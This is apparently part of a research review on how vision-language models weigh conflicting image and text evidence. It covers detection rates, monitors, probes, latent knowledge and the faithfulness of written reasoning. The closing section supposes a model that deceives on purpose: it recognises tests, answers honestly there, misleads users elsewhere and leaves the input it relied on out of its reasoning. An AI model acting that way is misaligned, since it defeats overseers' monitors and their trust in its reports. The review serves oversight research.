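The models' answers were unstable even with reliable material, so the switch rates alone exaggerate the effect of the misleading versions. The last column is more convincing evidence, because if the models had chosen among the 11 wrong answers at random, only about 9% of switches would have gone to the suggested finding.

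The models could hardly read these X-rays, which is a serious weakness. Without added material they identified between 8.3% and 35.8% of them, and guessing would score 8.3%. Llama-3.2 got 20 of the 240 right, exactly the guessing rate, so it probably had few correct readings to abandon. Poor reading may also explain why models rarely adopted the finding suggested by another patient's X-ray, since a model has to recognise a finding before it can be misled by it.

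### Documents that a system finds for itself

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for relevant documents and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. The search program, called a retriever, turns the question and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by similarity to the question.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaos in the Text* that retrievers work well on collections of only text or only images but badly on mixtures. Adding irrelevant text to a collection of images did much more harm than adding the same number of irrelevant images, because the retrievers generally give text higher scores. Suppose a relevant image scores 0.4 and an irrelevant one 0.2, while a relevant text scores 0.7 and an irrelevant one 0.5. Each kind is in the right order by itself, but in a mixed list the irrelevant text ranks above the relevant image. Training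 on each kind separately can't fix this, because adding a constant to every text score doesn't change the order of the texts.

The effect can be large. On a ranking score with a maximum of 100, CLIP averaged 48.1 on six separate collections and scored 9.2 on a mixed collection that combined all six. Some of the drop could come from having more documents to search, but correcting for the gap between text and image scores raised CLIP's result on the mixed collection to 36.0, which suggests that the gap caused most of it. Sun and colleagues also reduced the problem by training retrievers to rank text, image and combined versions of each document together.

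If the retriever leaves out the one image that contradicts the text, the answering model never receives conflicting evidence. An overseer who examines only that model would miss the omission.

When conflicting evidence does reach a model, the model often answers wrongly or not at all. Catapang (2026), in *When Image and Text Disagree*, tested four open models on 3,768 examples based on questions about charts and academic subjects. In some, the image supported the right answer and the text contradicted it; in some, only the text was right; and in others, neither was. Accuracy was 0.17 to 0.46 lower when the evidence conflicted than when it agreed. Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 31.7% of conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B fabricated answers in 51.9%.

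Tests that combine abstentions and fabrications into one hallucination score hide the difference that matters most to an overseer. Suppose two systems each fail to answer correctly on 40 of 100 conflicts. The first abstains on 35 and fabricates on 5, while the second abstains on 5 and fabricates on 35. Both score 40%, but if a person reviews every abstention, the first system leaves 5 wrong answers unnoticed and the second leaves 35.

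Abstaining is the best response when neither source supports the right answer, but a missed chance to answer correctly when one source clearly does and the system has good reason to trust it. An overseer also needs the abstention rate for sources that agree, because a model that abstained on 31.7% of questions whether or not the sources agreed wouldn't be detecting conflicts.

A model's accuracy can depend on the position of the evidence as well as its content. *The Cost of Context* (2026) reports that two medical models were more accurate when the crucial passage came at the end of the retrieved document.

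### Whether models report a contradiction

In *CLASH*, Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) tested whether models notice contradictions. They changed one object or attribute in the captions of everyday photographs and asked models about that detail. In the multiple-choice version, the options were the photograph's answer, the caption's answer, an unrelated answer and "Conflicting information – cannot answer". The table shows how often models reported the conflict across 1,289 examples.

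| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The prompts in *CLASH* told the models to report any contradiction between the picture and caption, so what Popordanoska and colleagues call spontaneous detection isn't quite spontaneous. The low scores are therefore more worrying than they look, because those models missed most contradictions even when told to report them. The high scores may overstate how well GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would do without the instruction. GPT-5 did worse on a small set of spatial contradictions, such as left versus right, reporting 68.2% of them.

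A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. InstructBLIP reported 64% of the contradictions, far more than most open models, but answered only 43% of questions correctly when the picture and caption agreed. InternVL 1.5 reported only 16% of the contradictions but answered 93% of questions correctly when the two agreed.

Models also missed most mismatches in medical cases. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) paired clinical text with the wrong images. Claude 3.5 caught 35.0% of the mismatches and GPT-4o caught 8.8%. Both are old models, and newer ones may do better.

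### What each check costs

The easiest way to find out how much a system relies on an image is to ask it the same questions without the image. This takes one extra run per question, and it would have shown immediately that GPT-5 did no better with the X-rays than with the records alone.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical model that received only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five multimodal models that also received the X-rays, so it is useful to check what a model answers without the image. But that answer depended on what replaced the X-ray. When Qwen3-VL-32B was asked whether a finding was present, it said "yes" 30.5% of the time with no image and never with random noise. An overseer should therefore try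 more than one replacement before treating the result as the model's prior.

Swapping the X-ray for another patient's is a better test. If a model uses the finding in the image, its answer should change more often when the new X-ray has the opposite label than when it has the same one. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48% of its correct answers when the label was opposite and 26% when it was the same. Mistral Small 4 changed 15% and 14%, so its answers changed for reasons that had little to do with the finding. The test needs labelled X-rays, so it suits an audit before deployment better than checks on each patient.

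To check a single case, an overseer can ask about the image alone and the text alone, then compare the answers. This takes two or three runs instead of one, and it works only if the model can interpret both sources. Take GPT-5's accuracies of 67% from the X-ray and 83% from the text, and assume that the errors are independent. When the two sources truly disagree, the answers differ if both are right or both are wrong:

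$$0.67\times0.83+0.33\times0.17\approx0.61.$$

When the sources agree, the answers differ if exactly one is wrong:

$$0.67\times0.17+0.33\times0.83\approx0.39.$$

If 20 of 1,000 records belong to the wrong patient, this check flags about 12 of them and about 380 correct records. If both accuracies were 95%, it would flag 18 of the wrong records and 93 of the correct ones. Reading each source more accurately therefore helps more than finding a cleverer way to compare them.

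Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the same dependence on ability. They tested sets in which half of the picture-text pairs matched. Asking GPT-4o separate questions, rather than simply asking it to report mismatches, raised its accuracy on diagrams of networks from 67.6% to 81.3% but lowered it on photographs from 76.3% to 68.7%. With separate questions, Llama-3.2 90B scored 10.2% on the photographs, where calling every pair a mismatch would have scored 50%.

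Pan and colleagues use a similar comparison to decide when to adjust a model's attention, but someone still has to specify which source the model should rely on.

Asking a model to report disagreement is easier, because it needs only an instruction. The wording matters. Speech models, for example, relied less on a transcript when warned that it was corrupted. Lee and colleagues tried two instructions on the 73 X-rays that GPT-5.5 had identified correctly. Naming the X-ray as the primary evidence had no clear effect. Telling GPT-5.5 to prefer the X-ray when the other material disagreed reduced the share of answers it switched after a misleading note from 76.7% to 41.1%.

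That instruction may also make the model less accurate when the note is correct. An accurate note raised GPT-5.5's accuracy across all the X-rays from 30.4% to 70.8%, and a model that disregards notes would lose this benefit. Lee and colleagues didn't test the new instruction with accurate notes.

An overseer with access to a model's activations, which most users of commercial models lack, can also try to read the model's decision before it answers. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. But Vankadaru and DuTell's mid-depth readout worked much better in some models than in others, so the overseer has to validate it for each model. The evidence also comes from everyday and synthetic pictures, so a hospital would have to test the readout on its own scans.

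The last option is for the system to abstain and pass the case to a person. If a wrong answer does as much harm as 20 unnecessary reviews, the system should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%. That chance is hard to estimate. Lotfinia and colleagues found that systems weren't more confident when a correct answer depended on the part of the X-ray that showed the finding, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer rests on the image.

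Human review does at least help in radiology. On a balanced set of 200 of these questions, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%. Review mainly takes up the radiologists' time, and the false alarms in the example above would quickly use that up.

### When the overseer is also a multimodal model

People can't review every answer, so an overseer may use a second model as a monitor, but the monitor may make the same mistake if it reads the same misleading record. All ten models in Lee and colleagues' experiment were more likely to switch to the suggested finding after misleading text than after misleading images. When they switched answers after a misleading note, GPT-5.5 gave the suggested finding 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 84.2% of the time. Agreement between these two models would therefore be weak evidence that the note was right, even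 though different companies made them.

The answer under review can also mislead the monitor, because it is text that may contradict the image. In a related test, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, 2026) took 920 questions about everyday photographs that all 11 models had answered correctly, then sent each model a message asserting a wrong answer. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%.

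A monitor's position is somewhat different, because it would have instructions to look for errors. The models in this test also could not reason before answering. But an honestly mistaken user could send much the same message, and about half the time the models gave up an answer that the photograph clearly supported.

Small models were especially easy to mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 27.4% of its correct answers, compared with 84.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o mini kept 16.3%, compared with 69.9% for GPT-4o. CLASH also found large gaps between the companies' leading and cheaper models. Together, these results suggest that an overseer who uses a small general-purpose monitor to save money may get very little oversight.

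A small model trained for the task may be a better choice. After Popordanoska and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 15,000 examples, it flagged 76.9% of contradictions, up from none, and its accuracy on matching pairs fell only from 92.8% to 91.2%. But the test used the same kind of altered captions as the training, so it doesn't show that the model would detect a report attached to the wrong X-ray.

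A monitor that reads only text avoids the preference for text over images, but it can't detect a mismatch between a report and its image. It would pass a consistent, well-written report about the wrong patient. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* evaluated language models that look for errors in written reports, and lists as a limitation that they couldn't assess whether a report matched its image.

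It would probably be safer to show the monitor the image and record its reading before it receives the report or the other model's answer. The text then can't influence that reading, and an ordinary program can compare the two answers. The monitor would still need to read images well, and if its accuracy were the same as in the earlier calculation, false alarms would be just as common.

The overseer should also measure which type of source the monitor favours on the task it will do. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* found that models often favoured images over text when the evidence contradicted what they had learned in training, and *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) warns that apparent reliance on text can partly reflect the order of the sources. Running the monitor a second time with the order reversed would reveal some of these order effects.

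Two monitors could be more useful together if one tends to follow the image and the other the text than if both favor the same source. When GPT-4.1 Mini missed a contradiction in CLASH, it usually gave the photograph's answer, while InternVL 1.5 more often gave the caption's. Used together, they would give different answers in many of the cases where neither reports the contradiction, and a person could review those cases.

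## Whether these measurements reveal a belief, and how to elicit it honestly

An overseer can compare a model's answers about a scan and a report without deciding whether the model believes either of them. Belief matters when the model's activations contain one answer and its reply gives another, because the overseer then needs to know whether the model failed to use information it had encoded, answered a different question, or withheld what it knew.

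### Criteria for belief

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Sceptics argue that a model knows nothing because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches it. Evolution favours people who leave more descendants, not people with true beliefs, but people still form true beliefs about many things. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text.

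The reply shows only that a model could have beliefs. Some sceptics also doubt that a system trained on words alone can refer to anything outside language. That objection is weaker for a multimodal model, because its training connects the word "blue" to pictures of blue things.

With people, the usual methods start from behaviour. Decision theorists infer beliefs from choices, and a scoring rule can extract an exact probability. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability $x$ and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ dollars if it doesn't. If the forecaster's real probability is $p$, the expected payment is

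$$1-p(1-p)-(x-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $x=p$. With $p=0.8$, an honest report earns 84 cents on average and a report of 1 earns 80 cents.

Paying for accurate probabilities doesn't work on a model that has no use for money. Developers could reward accurate probabilities in training, but that would change the model rather than reveal what it already believed, and they could score only the questions whose answers they knew.

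Philosophers in another tradition, including Donald Davidson, look for the beliefs that make the most sense of everything a speaker says and does, assuming that most of those beliefs are true and consistent. Neither this approach nor decision theory requires finding a belief inside the head. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside anyway, because a model's behaviour is limited and its activations are fully accessible. The first reason has weakened since 2024, because models now carry out long tasks as agents and there is much more behaviour to interpret.

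They propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

- Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. Hua and colleagues' probes did well here, recovering the labels of both picture and caption in all four models.
- Coherence means that it is logically consistent and survives rewording. The models in Barua and colleagues' experiment changed their answers in 20 to 25% of conflicts when the options swapped places.
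- Uniformity means that one way of reading the representation works across subjects. Gao and colleagues' probe failed an easier test, because it could no longer identify a vocal sound once a misleading text was present.
- Use means that the model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to produce its output. Vankadaru and DuTell provide some evidence of this, since removing part of the picture's information from three LLaVA models reversed 34 to 42% of the answers that had followed the picture.

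These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't identify one representation that meets all four criteria. Meeting a single criterion isn't enough. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that told true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy, but with only 40 to 60% accuracy when the test included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had learned something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. A probe trained on photographs with correct captions could fail in the same way, by detecting the word in the caption instead of what the picture shows.

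### Information that a model may not use

When a probe finds the right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one, this may not mean the model knew the right answer. Hong and Quan do not draw that conclusion about models that register a black picture, and they cite a patching study as a reason for caution.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) asked three open models whether certain objects were in a picture. Zhang converted the activations at the last position into provisional answers and counted the right answer as encoded if it ranked first in at least one middle layer. By this measure, the models had encoded the right answer in 68.5 to 91.0% of their errors.

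For each wrong answer, Zhang then reran the model with activations copied from a run in which it had answered correctly. Copying at any one layer and position corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL and at most one of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer has no causal effect on the model's final answer.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. To avoid transplanting a right answer, Zhang used source runs whose right answer was the opposite of the one needed to correct the error. If a model says "no" when the right answer is "yes", the source run is one in which the model correctly said "no". Copying activations that led to "no" into a run that already says "no" should leave the answer unchanged, whether or not the middle layers matter.

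One attention head in InternVL3 seemed to be an exception, because copying its output corrected 26% of errors. In a second sample, copying corrected 32%, but random noise of the same size corrected 14%, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the head.

The count of encoded answers is also doubtful. According to Zhang, the middle layers showed "yes" in 95 to 100% of the cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but showed "no" in under 5% of the cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Middle layers that favoured "yes" for every picture would produce the same split. The separate error counts for Qwen2.5-VL don't match this pattern, so the explanation may not apply to all three models. Adding the middle-layer scores to LLaVA's final scores corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers, which also looks like a general shift toward "yes".

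Huang and Chang's shape-counting network is better evidence that a model can fail to use information that a probe can read. The count was readable from the network's late activations, but those activations had no effect on its answer.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often this happens in larger models. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. They converted the activations at the picture's positions into rankings of words and checked whether, for example, "yellow" ranked above other colours where the car was. One classifier combined these rankings across layers, and another checked that the model had located the object. Using both classifiers, they found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

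The classifiers make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. Let $u$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present. The classifiers found no evidence in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors, and the published bound implies that this rose to about 69% when noise partly hid the object. The calculation assumes that they would find nothing at least that often if the evidence were truly absent. The errors without evidence then account for at least $0.69(1-u)$ of the total, which can't exceed 0.156:

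$$u\ge 1-\frac{0.156}{0.693}\approx 0.775.$$

The same calculation gives at least 61.0% for Qwen.

So the information was probably present in most errors, but that doesn't show the model could have used it. To test this, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text to the object at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which they had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their account, though objects that are easy for a classifier to read may also be easier for the model.

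Other interventions had larger effects. For example, Gao and colleagues copied activations at the answer position, and Pan and colleagues changed 30 attention heads. Unlike Zhang's source runs, these interventions favoured the answer the experimenters were trying to produce. The results show that models use information from the sound or picture, but not that they use the same information a probe reads.

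Vankadaru and DuTell came closer to finding out how the models represent the information they use. In the three LLaVA models, they replaced 256 dimensions of the activations at the picture's positions with values from a grey version of the picture. This reproduced about two thirds of the effect of removing the colour. But that fraction was no larger than those dimensions' share of the activations' variance, and they found no smaller set that was specific to the decision. The evidence for an eagle seems to be part of the model's general representation of the picture, not a separate component that an experimenter could label as the belief.

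### Belief or obedience

A model that repeats a caption's colour may believe the caption, or it may assume that the user wants the caption's colour.

In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) found that two older models accepted 75 to 80% of statements that a picture plainly contradicted. Telling the models to answer only from the image didn't reliably help. Thube attributes this to training that rewards agreeableness. When Thube reversed a true statement, such as by replacing "left" with "right", the models changed their verdict only 1 to 3% of the time. A model that accepts both versions can't coherently believe both. It may be deferring to the user, or it may just have a habit of writing "true". A neutral question, such as which side the car is on, would help distinguish these explanations.

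Thube also corrected 23% of LLaVA-1.5's errors by copying activations from runs in which the model had rejected a false statement. Thube locates this effect in cross-attention layers, which LLaVA-1.5 doesn't have, so it is unclear what the experiment changed.

Keeping the picture fixed and changing only the question gives a cleaner test. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models the recoloured pictures from *Pixels Versus Priors*, such as the blue strawberry, and asked about either this strawberry or strawberries in general. Accuracy on the general questions was only 17.7 to 55.7%. They then kept the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. In those cases the model answers "blue" for this strawberry and "red" for strawberries in general, but the difference doesn't mean that its belief about the strawberry has changed.

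Switching off a set of attention heads, 2.5 to 4.8% of the total, made 68 to 96% of answers about the colour of strawberries in general switch to the colour shown in the picture. It changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers about the strawberry in the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the picture by default and need these heads to answer from stored knowledge. The heads might instead carry information about which question to answer. Either way, an intervention can reverse a model's answer without changing the information the model has taken from the picture.

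Instructions can help separate obedience from belief. If the prompt names a source, as Hua and colleagues' prompts did, the model doesn't have to guess which one the user means. The experimenter should also test the opposite instruction. A model that can both use the picture and ignore it when told to, but sides with the caption when given no instruction, may be guessing what the user wants. The small models in *Seeing or Knowing?* usually couldn't do both. Giving the model an option to report the conflict, as in *CLASH*, also helps because it then doesn't have to choose a side.

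A warning that a source is unreliable is less useful for distinguishing belief from obedience, since it should make a model rely on that source less in either case. The warning is more informative when the model relies on the source anyway. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL a misleading hint about the colour of a polygon, attributed it to an earlier annotator, and added that it might be incorrect. The model chose the hinted colour in 43 of 49 scenes that it had answered correctly without the hint. The hint was weak evidence and didn't tell the model to do anything, so the model may have learned to choose any option that the prompt singles out.

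In the best control, the experimenter would change what the user asks for, keep the evidence the same, and then ask a question whose answer depends on the disputed fact. Suppose the picture shows a blue car beside a red garage door, and the caption says the car is red. The experimenter asks for the car's colour according to the caption, then asks whether the car matches the door. A model that merely follows the first instruction should answer "red" and then "no", while one that believes the caption should answer "red" and then "yes".

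### Orderly weighing and a model of the scene

Barua and colleagues could predict most models' preferences well by adding the evidence from the text and the picture. This may work because the models represent the scene, or because they learned a separate mapping from inputs to answers for each kind of question. We can't tell which from the good fit, or from Vankadaru and DuTell's finding that models process pictures in much the same way with and without a conflict.

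If an AI answers questions using an internal model of the scene, its probabilities should also agree across questions. If the garage door is clearly red and the AI gives a probability of 0.2 that the car is the same red, it should also give about 0.2 to the statement that the car matches the door. If blurring the car raises the first probability to 0.5, the second should rise to 0.5 too. If the AI had instead learned to answer each question separately, we would have no particular reason to expect the two probabilities to stay equal.

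Information about how the evidence arose should also affect a model's answers. If the prompt mentions that the photographer used a blue filter, the car's blue appearance becomes weak evidence about its paint, but its outline is as informative as before. The model's answers about the colour should therefore change, but not its answers about the type of car. A good reasoner would also give a caption less weight if the prompt mentioned that its author had seen only the same photograph. An additive rule with fixed weights can't make that adjustment.

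Editing the activations would be a stronger test. In models that process the picture before the question, the activations at the picture's positions can't depend on the question. An experimenter could make one edit there, to change the car from blue to red, and then ask many questions. If an edit found with questions about colour also changed the answer about the garage door, both answers would probably depend on the same representation. Vankadaru and DuTell edited activations at these positions but measured only the choice between the two disputed answers.

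A rich enough mapping could pass all these tests. But if its answers stayed consistent across questions, evidence and internal edits, it would differ little in practice from a model of the scene.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show, and people judge its plans by the predicted video. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might represent the fact that the diamond is gone, even though the video looks fine. The problem is how to get the system to report that fact.

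A reporter, a component that answers questions using the system's activations, can be trained on cases where people know the answer, but two very different reporters could do equally well in training. One translates what the system represents about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would say. Their answers differ when the video is misleading, and in those cases people may be unable to supply the right answer for training.

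A conflict between modalities is a small version of this problem in which the experimenter knows what each source contains. The caption takes the place of the misleading video. The experimenter trains a reporter on photographs with true captions, then tests it on a photograph of a dog captioned as a cat. The reporter should output "dog" if it translates the model's representation of the photograph, and "cat" if it predicts what someone reading only the caption would say.

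Gao and colleagues' probe for vocal sounds comes close to this test, and the result is discouraging. After training on recordings alone, the probe probably picked up the text's label when the text and the recording disagreed. Training a probe on such conflicts avoided this, but it required knowing the right answers, which people may not have in the original problem.

The comparison is limited because the experimenter knows what the sources contain but not what the model believes. If the model mistakes the dog for a cat, a reporter that outputs "cat" has reported the model's belief correctly, but the test would mark it wrong because the photograph shows a dog. Another limit is that people can easily check which animal is in a photograph, whereas the Alignment Research Center was concerned with systems that know things their overseers can't check.

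Hong and Quan's simpler method, which doesn't require a reporter, uses their likelihood scores to select the half of the questions that each model seems best able to answer. Average accuracy on that half was 4.7 points higher than on all the questions, while a random half gave no improvement. But the method was least useful for Pixtral, whose accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Pixtral most needed the check, because it was the model that most often registered a black picture and answered anyway.

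### Whether written reasoning names the source

If models reliably explained their answers, an overseer could read their reasoning to find out which source they had used. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested this with 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. They added a cue that favoured one answer, then changed it to favour the other. Some cues were in the text, such as a sentence that gave an answer, and some were in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object. When a model's answer changed with the cue, they used GPT-4.1 to check whether the reasoning mentioned the cue.

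Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, mentioned the cues much more often than the other models, which almost never did. Even so, they mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest this is because models treat explicit hints as more reasonable to rely on. Sometimes a model reasoned correctly toward one answer and then abruptly gave the other. An overseer could look for such reversals even when the reasoning never mentions a cue.

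A model can mention a misleading cue more often without resisting it more often. Rahimiakbar and colleagues marked a wrong answer in pictures of coloured polygons. Qwen2.5-VL chose that answer in 44 of 50 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation didn't mention the mark. When they also added a sentence endorsing the same wrong answer, the model chose it in 49 scenes, and its explanation left out both cues in only six.

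Those explanations were also incomplete. Of the 49, 35 mentioned only the sentence, three only the mark, five both and six neither. The mark alone had misled the model in most of these scenes, so an explanation that mentions only the sentence may leave out part of the cause. To find out whether it does, the experimenter would have to remove each cue in turn and see whether the answer changed.

The newer Qwen3.5 mentioned at least one cue in all 48 of its scenes with both cues, and followed the cues in exactly half of those scenes. A mention therefore gave no indication of whether the model had followed the cues.

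Asking for better explanations didn't reliably help. In a set of 40 scenes, asking Qwen2.5-VL to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues eliminated the remaining silent errors, but the model still chose the endorsed wrong answer in 39. On recoloured photographs, the same request raised the share of silent errors from 83.1% to 95.4%. Across 12 model-task combinations, silent errors became more common in seven and less common in three.

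*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) points out that tests with one right answer can't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from difficulty with the question. It also describes a finding, labeled "seeing but lying", that models can score well on perception while reasoning unfaithfully. The word "lying" suggests an intent to deceive, which low faithfulness alone can't establish.

### Models with a reason to mislead

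None of these experiments gave a model a reason to hide what it had registered, and several of the checks would be less reliable if it had one. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help both deceivers and truth-tellers, so evidence that a model uses accurate information doesn't show that it will report that information. A deceptive model could also keep its false answers consistent. If it said that the blue car was red and then that the car matched the red door, the earlier test would wrongly suggest that the model believed the caption.

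If a model were trying to deceive, its written reasoning would be weaker evidence, because it could deliberately leave out the input it relied on. It might also recognise the test, since black pictures and absurd captions are easy to tell from ordinary inputs, and answer honestly there while misleading its users elsewhere. Probes don't depend on what the model writes, but a probe trained on ordinary mistakes may not work on deliberate deception.

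An experimenter could create this situation on a small scale by rewarding a model for reporting the caption's colour while also giving it a task that requires the car's real colour, such as sending each car to the right parking bay. If the model sent the cars to the right bays, that would show it had registered and used the real colour. The experimenter could then check whether probes and reporters trained on ordinary conflicts still recovered the real colour when the model's answer was false.
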